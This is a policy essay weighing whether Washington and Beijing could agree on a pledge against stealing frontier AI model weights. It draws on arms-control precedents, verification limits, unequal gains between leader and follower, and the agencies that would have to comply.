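The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreements. According to R Street, formal agreements on technology restrain the countries that honor them and give an advantage to those that don't.

R Street Institute blames the failure of two earlier arms agreements on difficult verification and how little countries lost by breaking the rules. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships by tonnage. The limits seemed to work for about a decade, but Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, after the other countries had planned their navies around them. Difficult verification fits this case poorly, because Japan left openly. It fits the Biological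 Weapons Convention of 1972 better. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programs in history, and the countries that complied did not know the program's extent.

The naval precedent matters much less for a rule that leaves each side free to build. Japan's departure hurt the other signatories because they had limited their shipbuilding, and a fleet takes years to replace. A no-theft commitment would not stop American companies from training models, buying chips or hiring researchers, so it would not have set back their own work if China later abandoned it. The United States would have lost whatever its spies could have stolen in the meantime, and they might need time to get back into Chinese networks. That is a small loss while American models are ahead.

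The biological weapons treaty is a closer precedent, because a state can hide theft as it can hide a laboratory. But a state that secretly broke a pledge not to steal models would gain little from having made it. China can already steal whatever American defenses fail to protect, and it would continue to do so. The United States would be worse off mainly if it relaxed its defenses or made a valuable concession to get the pledge, such as loosening chip controls. The biological weapons case is also less clear than R Street suggests, because the treaty did not persuade the United States to disarm. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969.

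An analysis in War on the Rocks that covered more than the US-Russian record found that states have reached arms control agreements in tense times as well as calm ones, and that the effects of violations are "often misunderstood." This weakens the claim that such agreements usually backfire, but it doesn't show that a ban on theft would last after a state violated it.

R Street also accepts "voluntary norms" and crisis channels. It opposes enforceable limits on AI development, so its argument applies to treaties that would cap training. The argument is weak against a simple promise not to steal models, even a legally binding one, as long as neither side relaxes its security.

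### Violations that inspectors can't see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to agreement is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers that state. *Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why some technologies make this harder. If a weapon looks like its civilian counterpart, other states need spies or intrusive inspections to tell them apart. If the technology is also used in many other activities, an inspection exposes those too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this to AI by comparing missile silos, which are easy to recognize, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons.

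Theft is hard to monitor because no government will let inspectors watch its spies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate chips, detect large training runs and check that tests of a model are genuine, but none of these would show that a spy agency had not broken into a rival's server.

Their survey also covers whistleblowers and interviews, which they think could verify a wide range of claims. An officer who objected to a theft could reveal it, but perhaps much too late. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet germ weapons program from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons opened for signature.

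Daley suggests, as a partial answer, that governments decide for themselves how much verification is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither side based its number on the science of detecting explosions. They never agreed on a number, but later that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors. Governments could similarly accept a pledge on theft without inspections and rely on developers to watch their own servers, though developers would catch only the less skilled thieves, usually after the model had been copied and taken.

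A government can also use contractors or criminals and deny involvement. In the distillation dispute, the American agencies claimed only that Beijing was "likely" aware of what the companies were doing (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

One reply is to write rules for companies, which would apply whoever the attacker was. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) gives the example of a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group with suspected links to the Chinese state used Claude to automate spying on about 30 organizations. Khalid argues that rules on what AI companies must detect, log and report might have stopped it, while screening users by nationality would not have. Such rules could also help against distillation, but would do less against hackers who break in with their own tools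 and erase the records.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* is more optimistic about AI rules in general, because only a handful of companies in each country train frontier models. With so few companies, it would be easy to list those whose weights a pledge protected and to tell them what to report. But the pledge has to restrain potential thieves, who far outnumber developers.

The detection problem rules out a treaty whose members insist on proof of compliance. Governments could still make a pledge, since they sometimes make promises without being able to verify compliance, as they did in 2015. The pledge's effect would be limited, because a government that expected never to be caught would have little to fear from breaking it.

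### Arguments about motive

Kimmel and Burke both see disputes over intent as a weakness of the 2015 pledge. A ban on copying weights for any purpose would avoid those disputes.

But such a ban would require more of intelligence agencies. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* doubts that either country will give up using AI to attack software, recruit informants or disrupt an enemy's AI systems. These are uses of AI rather than thefts of it, but a stolen model would help an agency disrupt an enemy's AI systems, because the agency could search its own copy for weaknesses without the developer noticing. Each government might therefore see the model it most wanted to steal as a military target.

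The word "security" is ambiguous too. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for AI to be "secure and controllable," he could mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. A promise not to copy unpublished weights would be less ambiguous.

Disagreement over a thief's intent is therefore a serious objection to any commitment, even a voluntary one, that depends on motive. It does not defeat a commitment that depends only on what was taken, as long as both governments are willing to have it cover thefts committed for national security.

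### Unequal gains

A country that is behind in AI has more to gain by stealing models, so it gives up more under a ban on theft. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) helps show how large the difference could be. It uses an economic model of an agreement to pause frontier AI, made between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (knowledge that reaches it from the leader). In the model, diffusion initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

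That figure comes from an assumed scenario, not from measurements of China, and Gan does not separate theft from legal diffusion, such as reading published research. If a tenth of the diffusion came from theft, ending the theft would slow the follower's initial progress by about 8 percent and would not slow the leader.

In Gan's model, a pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. Both countries can gain from a pause because it reduces the risk of catastrophe and saves money on development. The country that is behind would gain much less from a ban on theft alone. If it expects to lose from the ban, the deal would not be worthwhile for it even if monitoring were free.

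Kimmel suggests that China may resist limits on AI until it catches up with the United States, as it appears to be doing with nuclear weapons. Daley describes the opposite problem for an agreement to warn each other about large training runs. The country that is behind would welcome the warnings, but a leader that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to give them. Negotiators could in principle combine the two agreements, with the leader promising warnings and the follower promising not to steal models.

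Many of the experts who want talks would oppose such a trade. Thorbecke argues that the two governments should not exchange tariff truces or access to chips for promises about shared risks. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, oppose any negotiation.

The current administration may not want to offer much anyway. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails beyond the new alert system because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent said American companies' lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, AsiaOne reported. Scher and Thiergart note that strong chip controls and very strong security for weights might also let the United States control frontier development without an international agreement, at least for a while. But American developers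 are probably far from that level of security.

The best reply is that the advantage may not stay so one-sided. China now has more closed models to protect, and Sheehan thinks the American lead in testing and safeguards is far from guaranteed. If Chinese developers caught up, Beijing would gain more from a ban on theft. But Washington would also want Chinese weights more, so American spies might become harder to restrain than Chinese ones.

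Unequal gains threaten a voluntary pledge as much as a treaty, because both work only if the country that is behind complies. That country might still sign under pressure, as China did in 2015 when it faced sanctions, but it would have good reason to start stealing again once the pressure eased.

### Negotiators who don't control the spies

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the US and Chinese governments may be unable to carry out an AI agreement even if their leaders want one, because the officials with power are not the ones who understand frontier models. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap." The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can't control their release. In April 2026, the White House forced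 out CAISI's new head after four days. China's foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but lacks the rank, budget and technical skill to direct the security agencies or the military.

Asia Society focused mainly on testing models and setting safety thresholds. For a no-theft commitment, the more important gap is between the people negotiating it and the people who would have to obey it.

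| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led the September talks | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Have experience testing frontier models | CAISI and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Would have to obey a ban on theft | The NSA and other intelligence agencies | The Ministry of State Security and the military |

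The lack of testing expertise would matter fairly little, since officials can forbid copying a model without measuring its abilities, though they would need some technical help to define which models the ban covered. The lack of authority matters more. Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the early rounds of the dialogue and notes that some of the most important Chinese officials may rarely meet their American counterparts. Diplomats could therefore agree on a text that the intelligence services had no part in writing and did not intend to follow.

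Governments can overcome this when they want to, as they did in the 2015 talks, when Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's police and security services. Bessent's role may also be less of a problem than it seems. R Street objects that the Treasury has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety," but the Treasury administers American sanctions, which were the main threat behind the 2015 pledge. That makes it better suited to negotiating an agreement on theft than one on testing.

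Another reply, from Godek and Elmgren, is that Washington and Beijing have sustained talks on shared risks in the past when they met regularly, kept the scope narrow and both saw some value in taking part. The Asia Society likewise expects progress through narrow confidence-building measures over at least one or two years, beginning with risks both sides recognize. It suggests starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse, but warns that Chinese hacking and distillation make cyber issues especially sensitive.

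Even an agreed channel can fail in a crisis. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried an existing hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Weak institutions therefore make a detailed, binding agreement unlikely for now. They are less of an obstacle to a short pledge that the two presidents could order their agencies to keep, though following up on suspected thefts would still require officials to respond to each other.

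### Whether shared rules cost less than accusations

Khalid argues, mainly from the record of chip controls, that Washington would give up less by agreeing on conduct than by pressing its complaints. In December 2025, the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing told customs officers to keep the chips out and Chinese companies to pause their orders. Khalid concludes that China will sacrifice a great deal for technological independence, so threats over theft are unlikely to achieve much. That is plausible, but the episode concerned a product China was trying to replace, so it doesn't show that sanctions on China's own AI companies would fail.

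Accusations are also hard to prove. The White House said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable, but Khalid points out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 15 days after Anthropic restored global access to Fable. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute thought this was too little time for distillation. His argument is strong but incomplete, because Fable had also been publicly available for a few days in June, according to Brookings. The White House had published no proof when Khalid wrote in September, so outsiders had little basis for judging the accusation.

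The accusations have done less diplomatic damage than some feared. In July, Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) warned that threats of sanctions could derail the planned talks, but the talks went ahead. However, the accusations have not won Washington any public promise of restraint.

Khalid calls agreement on conduct an option that nobody has tried, but the 2015 pledge was such an agreement, and the United States later accused China of breaking it. Khalid also wants rules about attacks on civilian infrastructure and about AI systems that act without orders, and regards the distillation complaint as the item most likely to damage the talks. The argument therefore supports shared rules in general more than a rule on theft. A pledge would not end the accusations either, but Washington and Beijing could then accuse each other of breaking a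 rule that both had accepted.
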